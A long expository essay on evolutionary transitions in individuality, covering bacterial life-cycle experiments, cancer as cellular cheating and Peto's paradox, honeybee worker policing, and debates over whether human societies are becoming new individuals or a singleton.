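Rainey and Kerr proposed that the first groups may have reproduced through their cheats. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014).

In an undisturbed tube of broth, some of these bacteria mutate and start to overproduce a glue. Their daughter cells stick together and form a mat at the surface, where they get oxygen. Making glue slows growth, so mutants that no longer produce it grow faster while still getting oxygen from the mat. Eventually there are too many of these cheats, and the mat collapses. But a cheat that has left the mat could mutate again and start a new mat elsewhere, which would make it a crude kind of reproductive cell.

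The team turned this into a life cycle with two phases. In the first, a single glue-making cell founded a mat, which had to stay intact for six days and produce cheats. In the second, the cheats grew on their own for three days and had to produce new glue-makers, one of which founded the next mat. In a first trial, the team put 120 lines through this cycle and did not replace those that failed. All were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because they had not produced cheats in time.

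For the main experiment, the team divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population. A parallel treatment differed only in that the team discarded the cheats and let glue-making cells found both phases.

| After ten generations | Success of lines at leaving new mats | Number of cells per mat |
|---|---|---|
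| Cheats used for reproduction | Rose | Fell |
| Cheats discarded | Rose | Rose |

Where the team discarded cheats, the lines improved because their cells grew better. Where cheats served as seeds, the lines improved because they switched between the two cell types earlier and more reliably, even though their mats held fewer cells. In the best line, the team traced this to a mutation in a DNA-repair gene. The mutation made a run of seven identical DNA letters in another gene prone to gain or lose a letter, which turned glue production off or on. This switch arose in only one lineage and spread to all eight lines of its population.

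Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe the result as a decoupling of fitness between lines and cells, though their measurements don't depend on that term. Rainey, a co-author, has since argued, together with Andrew Black and Pierrick Bourrat, that terms like "fitness decoupling" and "fitness transfer" are metaphors. Michod partly agrees, because "transfer" wrongly suggests that fitness is a fixed quantity that moves from one level to the other.

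They depend on the experimenters, who chose the founder, moved it to a fresh tube, and replaced the lines that died. In nature, something in the environment would have to do all of this. The life cycle was the same in both trials, but it lasted only when surviving lines could replace failed ones.

### Cancer as defection

Even a clonal body with a germ line has to deal with cells that mutate during its lifetime. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation that bodies need. They use "cheating" to mean breaking shared rules in a way that benefits the cell, and do not imply that cancer is an evolved strategy.

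| Form of cooperation | Cells in a healthy body | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Limited division | Divide only when the tissue needs it | Keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Die when damaged or unneeded | Survive |
| Division of labour | Do the work of their tissue | Lose their specialised form |
| Sharing resources | Use food and oxygen economically | Draw in blood vessels and consume more |
| Care of the surroundings | Maintain the protein framework around them | Break it down and invade |

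Loss of specialisation is the only failure of cell cooperation that Aktipis and colleagues found in every form of multicellular life, although the standard list of cancer's hallmarks omits it. Cancer is widespread. In one set of more than 9,000 animal autopsies, it appeared in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds.

Bodies have several layers of control against cancer. Inside the cell, overlapping checks can halt division, and a cell that starts multiplying abnormally may stop dividing permanently or kill itself. Many cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because the caps on their chromosomes shorten at each division. Tumours usually escape this limit by switching on telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds the caps.

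The layout of tissues also helps prevent cancer. In skin and gut, only stem cells and their immediate descendants keep dividing. Their other descendants soon reach the surface and fall off, taking most new mutations with them. Membranes under these tissues hold back cells that might spread. The immune system also does a kind of policing by finding and destroying many abnormal cells, although inflammation can help a tumour grow.

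An animal's brain has little to do with keeping its cells in line. Every cell carries its own copy of most of the controls, and a damaged cell can start its own death without a signal from elsewhere. So even the living things that look most like they have a central authority don't depend on it to keep their parts in line.

A tumour that gets past the controls may become more organised. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis suggests that colonies of cancer cells could compete with one another inside the body, and that selection would favour colonies whose cells cooperate, for instance by producing growth factors they can all use. Some cells might limit their own division to benefit relatives that divide indefinitely. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, successful defection can produce a rival group inside the whole.

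### Cancers that outlive their hosts

Almost every cancer dies with the body it started in, however much it grows, but a few have survived by spreading to other animals as living cells. One dog tumour spreads during mating, and all its cells descend from a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread facial tumours by biting each other, and the disease has killed a large part of the species since the 1990s.

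Soft-shell clams get a blood cancer that can affect up to 95% of a population, according to Aktipis and colleagues. Its origin was unclear when they wrote, but geneticists have since found that in many clams the cancer cells do not genetically match their host and belong to a lineage that has spread between clams through the water.

A transmissible tumour is again a Darwinian individual. It reproduces and varies, and its future no longer depends on one body's eggs or sperm. In effect, part of a mammal or a clam has become a parasite, living independently of its original body but unable to survive long without a host. The death of one host no longer ends the lineage, so selection between bodies affects it much less. These cancers seem to be rare, at least in mammals, partly because immune systems usually reject cells from another individual.

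### Peto's paradox

If any cell can start a cancer, a body with more cells should be at greater risk. For *C* cells, each with the same probability *p* of turning malignant in a given period, the chance of at least one cancer is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^C$$

Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, takes *p*, the chance that a given cell becomes cancerous, as one in a million. A body of 10,000 cells then has a 1% risk of cancer, and a body of three million cells is almost certain to develop it. Real bodies are far larger, and big animals also tend to live longer, which gives each cell more time to become cancerous.

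Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that this pattern does not hold across species. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet they do not get thousands of times more cancer. The pattern does appear within a species. Taller people get more cancer than shorter ones, as Lynch (2025) notes in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*.

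Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) claimed in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* that there was no such puzzle. They analysed autopsy records for 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Earlier studies had used the proportion of animals with cancer in each species, but Butler and colleagues modelled the number of cancers directly, allowing for the number of autopsies. They found that larger species do have more malignant tumours.

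They also estimated how fast body size had evolved along each species' line of descent. Birds and mammals whose size had evolved faster had less cancer than others of the same size. They took this as a sign that better defences had evolved alongside size. By their estimate, an Asian elephant has the cancer risk expected of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger.

Compton, Vincze and colleagues replied in *Paradoxical indeed* (2025) that this misreads Peto. He said that cancer rose far less with size than the number of cells would predict, not that it was unrelated to size, and Butler's own evidence for better defences fits that. They also criticised the measure of evolution because it counts rapid shrinking as well as rapid growth, and a small species might have inherited strong defences from a large ancestor.

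The two sides have measured much the same effect of body mass on cancer and disagree mostly about what to call it. In the figures that Simons quotes, cancer becomes nearly three times as common, rising from about 2.5% to about 7% of animals, as body mass increases about 3,000-fold (eight natural-log units). Simons points out that this slope, 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in mass, lies within the range that Compton's team had already published.

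The data are not very good, however. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets with methods that account for uncertainty. Heavier mammals had more malignant tumours but were less likely to die of cancer. Among amphibians, malignancy rose with both body mass and lifespan. Most of these effects had wide margins of error. With fewer than 25 autopsies, it is hard to tell a species with a 10% cancer rate from one with no cancer. Almost all the records come from zoos. Published malignancy rates for Asian elephants range from 0.4% to 14.6%.

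No one knows exactly how much cancer an elephant would get without its defences, as Simons concedes. The naive formula surely overstates the difference in risk between large and small animals, since their cells do not work at the same rate. The dispute was still going in February 2026, when *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (Compton, Boddy and colleagues, 2026) responded to a further paper by Butler's team on whether lineages that split into new species faster get more cancer. A review from the same year, *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies Under the One Health Framework*, still treats the paradox as real.

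The defences themselves are easier to establish. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps damaged cells kill themselves. Dujon and colleagues report that rodents heavier than 10 kg shut down telomerase in their body cells, and that the cells of naked mole rats stop dividing unusually early when they touch their neighbours. Different lineages evolved different defences, presumably because animals with weaker ones died of cancer before they had finished breeding. That process needs many bodies, some of which die, but a singleton would be a single global body, and one fatal cancer would end it.

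Strong cancer defences may also persist after a lineage no longer needs them. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* (2025) considers how cancer suppression evolves as lineages change size. Birds are the obvious candidates for retained defences because they descend from much larger dinosaurs. Such defences might help explain why cancer is rarer in birds than in mammals (1.9% against 2.8% in zoo animals), although the difference could have many other causes.

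## Honeybee colonies: policing among relatives

The cells of an animal's body are almost genetically identical, so there is little evolutionary conflict among them. Honeybee workers from the same hive, by contrast, have an average relatedness (*r*) of only about 0.3, because their queen mates with about ten males. Every worker also has ovaries that can produce sons. Yet hardly any workers reproduce while the queen is alive, largely because workers eat one another's eggs.

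### The colony as an individual

A honeybee colony consists of a queen, tens of thousands of her worker daughters and, in season, some males. The queen lays nearly all the eggs, and the workers build the comb, collect food, feed the young and defend the nest. Workers cannot mate, so a worker that left the hive could not found a colony. Her fitness outside the group is close to zero by Michod's measure.

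Colonies reproduce by swarming. A queen leaves with thousands of workers to start a new nest, and a new queen takes her place in the old one. Colonies also produce males that mate with queens from elsewhere. Since colonies compete for nest holes and flowers, and pass on some of their differences, selection can act between them. A swarm is much bigger than a fertilised egg, but normally only its queen will have offspring, so the colony still passes through a narrow genetic bottleneck of one queen and the sperm she has stored.

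Van Gestel and Tarnita (2017), in *On the origin of biological construction, with a focus on multicellularity*, count colonies like the honeybee's among the unambiguous units of biological organisation, alongside animals and plants. Biologists call such colonies eusocial because some members specialise in helping others reproduce. Abel Bernadou, Boris Kramer and Judith Korb set a stricter test in Nonacs, Helanterä and Kapheim's collection *Social evolution and the what, when, why and how* (2023). They argue that a colony has completed the transition, and become a superorganism, only if its workers are sterile, because otherwise the reproductive interests of its members do not align. Honeybee workers are anatomically able to lay eggs but are sterile in practice, so it matters what stops them from laying.

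### When eating another worker's egg pays

In bees, wasps and ants, a fertilised egg normally becomes a female and an unfertilised egg becomes a male. A worker can therefore have sons without mating. Whether other workers should tolerate those sons depends on how many mates the queen had.

A male bee has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are identical. Two workers with the same father share the whole paternal half of their genes and, on average, half of the maternal half, which makes their relatedness 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Workers with different fathers share only through their mother, at 0.25. If the queen has *k* mates who father equal numbers of workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*k*, and their average relatedness is 0.25 + 0.5/*k*. A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to his mother:

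$$r_{\text{nephew}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.25 + \frac{0.5}{k}\right) = 0.125 + \frac{0.25}{k}$$

A worker's relatedness to her brothers, the queen's sons, is 0.25 however many mates the queen had. Some males father more workers than others, so biologists set *k* to an effective number of mates, which is lower than the actual number.

| Queen's effective mates, *k* | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Gain from replacing one with a queen's son |
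|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.188 | +0.063 |
| 12 | 0.146 | +0.104 |

If the queen has mated with only one male, a worker benefits genetically when other workers' sons replace the queen's sons. If the queen has mated with more than two males, a worker benefits when the queen's sons replace other workers' sons, so she gains from eating a worker-laid egg as long as a queen-laid egg takes its place.

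A worker would still gain by laying eggs, because her relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons but only 0.25 to the queen's. Her full sisters would gain too, because their relatedness to her sons is 0.375. But in a colony with many fathers, most of the other workers are her half-sisters. Their relatedness to her sons is only 0.125, so they lose when she lays, much as most of the genome loses when one gene distorts inheritance.

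### What happens to workers' eggs

In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers treat worker-laid male eggs differently from queen-laid ones. They put both kinds into colonies that had a queen and counted the survivors a day later. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) gives the totals across 20 colonies: 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived (0.7%), compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%).

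Policing is probably less wasteful than the loss of more than half of the queen's eggs suggests, because handling probably accounts for much of that loss. The experimenters moved eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. When nobody disturbs the queen's male eggs, workers remove only about a tenth of them over two days, and she soon replaces most of those.

Christian Pirk and colleagues suggested that the workers were just clearing away eggs that could not develop. Ratnieks and Wenseleers argue in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008) that this now looks wrong. Honeybees do not remove dead queen-laid eggs in the way they remove worker-laid ones, and colonies without a queen can raise large numbers of workers' sons. Workers probably recognise the queen's eggs by a chemical mark she leaves on them.

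Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers lay eggs in an ordinary hive. In the four colonies he chose, the queen had one form of an enzyme and most of her workers also had another form, inherited from their fathers. An egg containing the second form could not be the queen's. He found 8 such eggs among 413 collected within two hours of laying, but only 4 among 1,549 exposed to workers for up to sixteen hours.

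These counts miss the eggs that workers had already eaten. In a separate trial, workers removed half of the worker-laid eggs in about 27 minutes. Correcting for this, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though his data were consistent with 4% to 14%. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Visscher called this a stalemate, in which a few workers, perhaps one in 10,000, keep laying eggs and the others keep eating them.

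### Does policing deter workers from laying?

Policing could also discourage workers from laying eggs. If workers' eggs almost never survive, selection favours workers that put their effort into raising the queen's offspring.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculated how many workers should lay if nobody policed them. They assume that a laying worker does no other work. As more workers lay, each one's eggs face more competition and the colony has fewer hands left to raise the young. In a large colony, laying stops paying once the share of workers doing it reaches

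$$\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

where *r* is the average relatedness among workers. This comes to 14% when the queen has one mate (*r* = 0.75) and 54% in the honeybee (*r* = 0.3). Kinship alone therefore cannot explain why almost no honeybee workers lay.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine wasp species. They measured policing by how much less likely worker-laid eggs were to survive than queen-laid eggs, and counted workers with active ovaries as reproductive.

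| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, with queen | Reproductive workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8.0% | 8% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 93% | 5.7% | 11% |
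| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 88% | 11.9% | 12% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41% | 32.0% | 26% |

Fewer workers were reproductive in species where policing was more effective (correlation −0.94). In colonies with a queen, more workers were reproductive in species with higher relatedness, the opposite of what would be expected from kinship alone. But in colonies without a queen, where policing normally stops, fewer workers were reproductive when relatedness was higher. So kinship does restrain laying, but in colonies with a queen, stronger policing among less closely related workers hides this effect.

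Ten species is a small sample, and nine of them belong to one family of wasps, although the result held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for shared ancestry. The comparison with queenless colonies also doesn't isolate the effect of policing. A colony that cannot replace its queen is dying, so its workers have less to gain from working, and they no longer receive the chemical signals from the queen and brood that help keep their ovaries inactive. Still, the comparative evidence and the egg experiments support the same conclusion.

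The reason policing evolved in each species is less certain, but the queen's number of mates clearly matters in the saxon wasp. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* notes that its workers police when their queen has mated several times but not when she has mated once. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also describe a comparison of 90 species of ants, bees and wasps. On average, workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% where the reverse was true.

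European hornets do not fit the relatedness explanation well, because their queens usually mate once and their workers police anyway. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists have given too little weight to efficiency. If laying workers neglect other tasks, policing can benefit the whole colony even where relatedness alone would favour tolerance. An earlier comparison of 50 species found no effect of relatedness on whether males were workers' sons, and even the larger comparison leaves much of the variation unexplained.

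### A queen who does not rule

In a honeybee colony, the workers do the policing. Any worker can eat an egg that seems to have been laid by another worker. The queen lays eggs and gives off chemical signals that affect what workers do, but she does not direct the policing.

Queens eat workers' eggs in some other species, particularly those with small colonies. A queen is twice as closely related to her own sons as to her daughters' sons, so she benefits from policing no matter how many males she mated with. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, the queen may kill up to 70% of workers' eggs, yet about half of the adult males are workers' sons. A honeybee queen could hardly inspect every egg in a hive of 30,000 or 40,000 workers, whereas the workers are already spread across the comb.

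Workers also control who becomes a queen. A female honeybee larva can become a queen or a worker, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about half would become queens if larvae controlled their own development. The actual figure is about one in 10,000. Workers raise a few larvae in large cells on a rich food called royal jelly and give the rest too little food to become queens. *Melipona* workers cannot do this because their queens are no bigger than workers and grow in identical sealed cells. As a result, many more *Melipona* females develop into queens than the colony needs, and workers kill the surplus.

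A web page from the University of Sussex describes worker insects as "to some degree oppressed", but not slaves, because they pass on their genes by raising siblings. In honeybees, most of that oppression comes from other workers. A colony can therefore suppress nearly all reproduction by its members without anything like the single decision-making agency that defines a singleton.

### One mate first, many mates later

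Policing pays when queens have many mates, but that is also when helping would be hardest to get started. A worker who raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers has an average relatedness to them of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.25 + \frac{0.5}{k} + 0.25\right) = 0.25 + \frac{0.25}{k}$$

compared with 0.5 for her own offspring. By Hamilton's rule, helping pays if she can raise more than 2*k*/(*k* + 1) siblings for each offspring she gives up. With one mate the threshold is 1, so helping pays if it is even slightly more productive than breeding alone. It rises to 1.33 with two mates and 1.85 with twelve.

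Boomsma (2009) argues in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* that permanently sterile castes have arisen only in families where both parents mated for life. For most bees, wasps and ants, this means the queen mates with one male and stores his sperm, since he dies long before she does. In such a family, siblings and offspring have equal genetic value to an individual on average, so a small but lasting advantage to helping is enough for selection to favor it.

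In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) used family trees to compare 267 species of bees, wasps and ants. They inferred that queens originally mated with a single male in all eight eusocial lineages they studied, and that mating with several males always evolved later. They were responding to the view, which Scientific American attributes mainly to the biologist Edward O. Wilson, that high relatedness results from living in colonies rather than causing it.

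The ancestral pattern does not prove that monogamy was the cause. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (2015) points out that if most ancestral species had singly mated females, the ancestors of the eusocial species would probably have had them too. By the same reasoning, producing males from unfertilised eggs would be essential, since all eight lineages also do that. In the paper's model, monogamy did not consistently favour the evolution of sterile workers. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reworked the model to include genes that make workers partly sterile and a wider range of conditions, and concluded that monogamy does promote voluntary sterility.

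The effect of monogamy also depends on who imposes sterility. *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role* describes an analysis in which monogamy helps sterility evolve if workers give up reproduction themselves, but makes no difference if their mother forces them to. More recently, Rees-Baylis and colleagues modelled mothers that underfeed their daughters and found that helping could evolve at lower relatedness. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replied that they had modelled situations that never occurred in nature.

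*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025) offers a reasonable middle position based on the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. In its model, eusociality could begin with two or even three mates per queen if colonies grew fast enough, but with only one mate per queen at the growth rate observed in the wasps.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, who stress the role of coercion in modern colonies, doubt that it played much part in the origin of eusociality, because elaborate policing makes sense only in a society that already exists. They also suggest that eusociality would be more common if coercion could easily produce it. The most likely history is therefore that close kinship led the first workers to help in the nest, and that policing became important later, as queens in some lineages took more mates and relatedness fell. By then a honeybee worker could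 not go back to breeding alone. A union of unrelated people or states would not have kinship to help it form.

### Workers that escape policing

A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to other males in the colony, so selection favours any trait that helps her get her own eggs raised. Ratnieks and Wenseleers give several examples. Workers of two Asian honeybee species enter unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing, and lay eggs there. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill a queen that eats their eggs. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells become dwarf queens, which make up 86% of the queens raised but only 22% of those that go on to head a colony.

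Policing can also continue when it no longer does any good. When a honeybee colony has lost its queen and cannot raise another, its workers' eggs are its last chance to leave descendants, and it normally stops policing and rears a final batch of males before it dies. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, by Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, describes a colony that kept policing even though 12.6% of its workers had active ovaries and were laying many eggs.

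In rare "anarchistic" honeybee colonies, many workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble the queen's. The workers' sons can then grow up in a colony that still has a queen.

Workers of the Cape honeybee, from South Africa, can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, so a worker can produce near-copies of herself without mating. In their own colonies, workers still remove worker-laid eggs faster than the queen's. But some Cape workers enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, whose workers fail to remove the intruders' eggs. The parasites multiply and do little of the work, until the host colony dwindles and dies. Surviving parasites can then invade another colony, much as a transmissible tumour outlives the animal it grew in.

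## Human states and societies: has a transition begun?

Some modern states have more than a billion citizens, most of whom are not close relatives, whereas honeybee workers in the same colony are at least half-sisters. Human societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, in which several communities share a leader, and then to city-states and nation states, which have since set up regional alliances and international organisations. Bostrom writes that "extrapolation of this trend points to the creation of a singleton", and he treats this as evidence that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

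His argument is about politics, and he does not claim that states are turning into organisms, but several biologists and anthropologists think something like that is happening. If they are right, a singleton might complete a transition that has already begun. Otherwise, the same trend could still lead to a world government, but not to a new individual.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tried to measure the change. He and Ayelet Shavit had already compared the origins of several multicellular organisms and insect colonies, and found that three things increased each time: size, specialisation and inseparability. Size is the number of parts in the whole. Carmel measures specialisation in people by the number of different occupations. Inseparability means that parts can no longer survive and reproduce apart from the whole.

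Carmel looked for these changes in human societies over the past 12,000 years. At each date he considered only the largest society, and noted when one first reached a new order of magnitude in size.

| When | Society | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15,000 years ago | Hunter-gatherer band | 25–40 |
| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Network of Natufian villages in the Levant | A few thousand |
| From 5,800 years ago | Uruk, a city-state in Mesopotamia | About 40,000 at its peak |
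| 5,100 years ago | Egypt under its first single king | 0.9 million |
| 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire | 17–35 million |
| AD 1500 | China | Over 100 million |
| 1982 | China | Over 1 billion |

Occupations multiplied too. Bands had two to four roles, such as hunting, gathering and perhaps toolmaking. The first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, including weavers, merchants, clerks and soldiers. Egyptian texts from about 3,900 years ago mention more than 60, the Roman Empire had several hundred, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 5,412.

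Inseparability is harder to measure. A few wolves or chimpanzees can leave their group, find mates and start a new group that has no further ties to the old one. Human settlers usually stay in contact with other societies, as the Greek colonies around the Mediterranean did, so Carmel does not count them as separate. He does count the Polynesian farmers who settled Easter Island in the twelfth or thirteenth century as separate. He thinks such breaks became very rare once cities appeared, because no small group of city dwellers had all the skills it would need. But he has no data on how often they happened. He infers their decline mainly from the growth of specialisation, so his evidence for inseparability is not independent of his evidence for specialisation.

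His way of measuring size is also biased, because he records only new highs and his line can never fall. If the largest society had 3 million people in one century, then 8, 5, 2 and 9 million in the next four, he would record 3, 8 and 9. Chance fluctuations could not produce a ten-million-fold increase, so the long-term growth is real. But the method leaves out how often large societies fell apart and how long growth stalled. For some 2,000 years after the Persian Empire, the largest states stayed between 10 and 100 million people.

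Carmel takes these collapses as a sign that the transition is at an early stage, and compares states to primitive organisms that hold together poorly and die young. That may be true, but it means he can fit both the rise and the fall of empires to his hypothesis.

He proposes four predictions that could test it better. As societies become more complex:

1. They should control their members more, and lose control only suddenly, in a collapse.
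2. They should meet more of their members' basic needs, such as food, health and safety.
3. They should win a growing share of their disputes with individuals.
4. Climate should have less effect on the size of their populations.

Researchers could check some of these by counting new regulations, government ministries, or court cases the state wins. Carmel thinks growing protection and growing control belong to the same process, since cells also gain protection when they become part of a body.

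All four predictions would also hold for an ordinary government that became richer and better organised, and none concerns whether societies reproduce. Confirming them would show that states had become more capable, which few people doubt.

### Bands that restrained their bullies

Carmel treats the hunter-gatherer band as the starting point, before any transition, but the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work suggests that an important step had already happened in such bands. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) explains the idea, which Boehm called guarded egalitarianism. Intense competition limits cooperation in most primate groups, but most hunter-gatherers known to anthropologists are fiercely egalitarian, and members of a band restrain anyone who tries to dominate the others.

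Paul Bingham has suggested that this may have begun with throwing. Humans throw much better than other primates, probably because throwing first helped them drive off predators and rival scavengers. The same skill would have let several weaker people punish a strong one from a distance. On this account, people could suppress competition before they had language or advanced reasoning, which evolved later, once cooperative groups could do better than others.

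This is similar to policing among honeybees, which also needs no leader. But honeybee workers prevent nearly all rival reproduction, whereas a bully whose band keeps him in check can still have children. Prosocial World accepts that selection within human groups continues and that the transition is incomplete. It calls human groups "crude superorganisms", a phrase from Peter Richerson, a founder of the modern study of cultural evolution.

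Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, argue that human evolution produced egalitarian societies with little internal competition, but that private property, rapid population growth and inequality later revived it. If competition was weakest in small bands, societies became less like organisms in one important respect as they grew larger and more specialised, and Carmel's growth figures might be a poor guide to how far a transition has gone.

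The early part of this history is uncertain because behaviour such as sharing food or defending one another leaves little trace in fossils. Townsend and colleagues therefore infer much of it from living apes and modern hunter-gatherers. Carmel notes that some societies were larger and unequal even before farming, in places where food was plentiful.

### From genes to culture

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) argue that the transition is still going on and that a change in inheritance is driving it. People get their genes from two parents, but they learn languages, skills, laws and technologies from many others. Waring and Wood argue that culture increasingly solves problems before genetic evolution can.

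Waring and Wood use the caesarean section as an example of culture taking over from genes. By saving mothers and babies who would otherwise have died, surgeons weaken natural selection against traits that make birth dangerous. As a result, a daughter born by caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. The operation also depends on medical training and science, which no individual could maintain alone. As culture takes over, people depend more on things that only groups can provide. Waring and Wood conclude that the cultural group is becoming the new individual.

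In a separate paper, Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compare the speed of genetic and cultural change with a version of the breeder's equation:

$$\Delta Z = \frac{h^2 S}{G}$$

Here $\Delta Z$ is how fast a trait changes, $h^2$ is the share of its variation that is inherited, $S$ measures how strongly selection favours it, and $G$ is the generation time. For genes, $G$ is the average age at which people have children. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on. If people had children at 25 but taught a skill one year after learning it, the skill would change 25 times as fast as a genetic trait, all else being equal.

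They also propose two numbers to track the transition. One is the share of people's traits that culture explains, compared with genes and culture together. The other is the share of differences in fitness that lies between groups:

$$T_\omega = \frac{\text{variance in fitness between groups}}{\text{total variance in fitness}}$$

Both should move from 0 towards 1 as a transition proceeds, but $T_\omega$ can be high when no new individual is forming. In the example used earlier to explain the Price equation, one group has eight cooperators out of ten and the other has two. Their average fitnesses are 13.2 and 10.8, so the variance between groups is 1.44. The variance within groups is only 0.16, which makes $T_\omega$ 1.44/1.60, or 0.9. Yet defectors leave more offspring than cooperators in both groups, and neither group has produced a daughter group. A high value shows that people's fitness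 depends heavily on which group they belong to, but it doesn't show that the groups are organisms.

Waring and Wood make a good case for a major transition in the broad sense, but a weaker one for a transition in individuality, because a group can hold the knowledge that keeps its members alive and still not be a living thing itself.

Dinah Davison and Richard Michod instead look for the new individual among traditions. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) summarises the pair's study of meat-eating and stone tools among early humans. To hunt large animals, people needed several traditions at once, including ways of obtaining tools and cutting up meat. Many of these traditions were useful only in combination, somewhat like the organs of a body. Davison and Michod argue that such groups of traditions went through a transition.

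In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) replies that a tradition is more like a trait than an individual. Making hand-axes is something people do, just as flying is something birds do. Even if Davison and Michod are right, the parts in their transition are customs rather than people or states, so a singleton would not be an obvious next step.

Another proposal, from Andersson and Czárán, is that early humans formed "socionts", each consisting of a closed group of people and its culture. They think socionts appeared more than half a million years ago, and possibly as early as two million years ago. Nejad Kourki doubts that any real group fits the description, because people and ideas moved too freely between bands, and the wider population that shared a language and culture was too loosely organised to act as a unit.

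### A transition stalled part way

Stearns (2007), in *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*, raised the possibility that humans have started a transition and stopped. According to Waring and Wood, he argues that migration makes groups genetically more alike and trade makes them depend on each other. Both weaken selection between groups, which requires groups that differ and can do better or worse than their neighbours.

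Even a little migration greatly reduces the genetic differences between groups. In a standard approximation from population genetics, if each group receives *M* migrants per generation from the population at large, the share of genetic variation that lies between groups settles at about 1/(1 + 4*M*). This share is 20% with one migrant per generation and about 2% with ten. Szathmáry similarly thinks that human groups are too short-lived for a major transition "in a purely biological sense".

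Waring and Wood reply that cultural differences matter more than genetic ones. A migrant's children carry the migrant's genes, but they may grow up speaking the local language and following local customs. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes several ways groups can stay different despite migration. Newcomers may copy the majority or the most admired people, and groups may punish anyone who breaks their rules. One culture can also replace another without a group dying out, since people can adopt other customs. Waring and Wood therefore think the transition is speeding up.

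This answers the genetic argument quite well. But according to Carmel, Stearns's case also rests on divided loyalties. As groups become larger and more interdependent, people belong to many at once, and cultural evolution favours cooperation with any one of them less strongly. Learning local customs does not stop loyalties from being divided in this way.

### Overlapping memberships

McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, bases a more basic objection on those overlapping loyalties. A group has to be a distinct thing before selection can make it into an individual. By McShea's test, a group is distinct if its parts have more or stronger connections with each other than with anything outside. A cell passes easily because it has a membrane and sits inside one tissue of one body.

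Human groups do less well on this test. The same person may belong to a family, a workplace, a tennis club and a church, and each includes people who don't belong to the others. Families extend beyond villages, and trade associations beyond countries. McShea compares this to a box of chocolates that have started to melt together. He adds that a chain of command is the wrong kind of hierarchy, because a captain gives orders to sergeants but sergeants are not parts of a captain.

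Waring and Wood think that membership need not be exclusive or permanent, as long as groups affect who survives and reproduces. They suggest that if competition between groups became stronger, groups might benefit from making membership exclusive, which would sharpen their boundaries.

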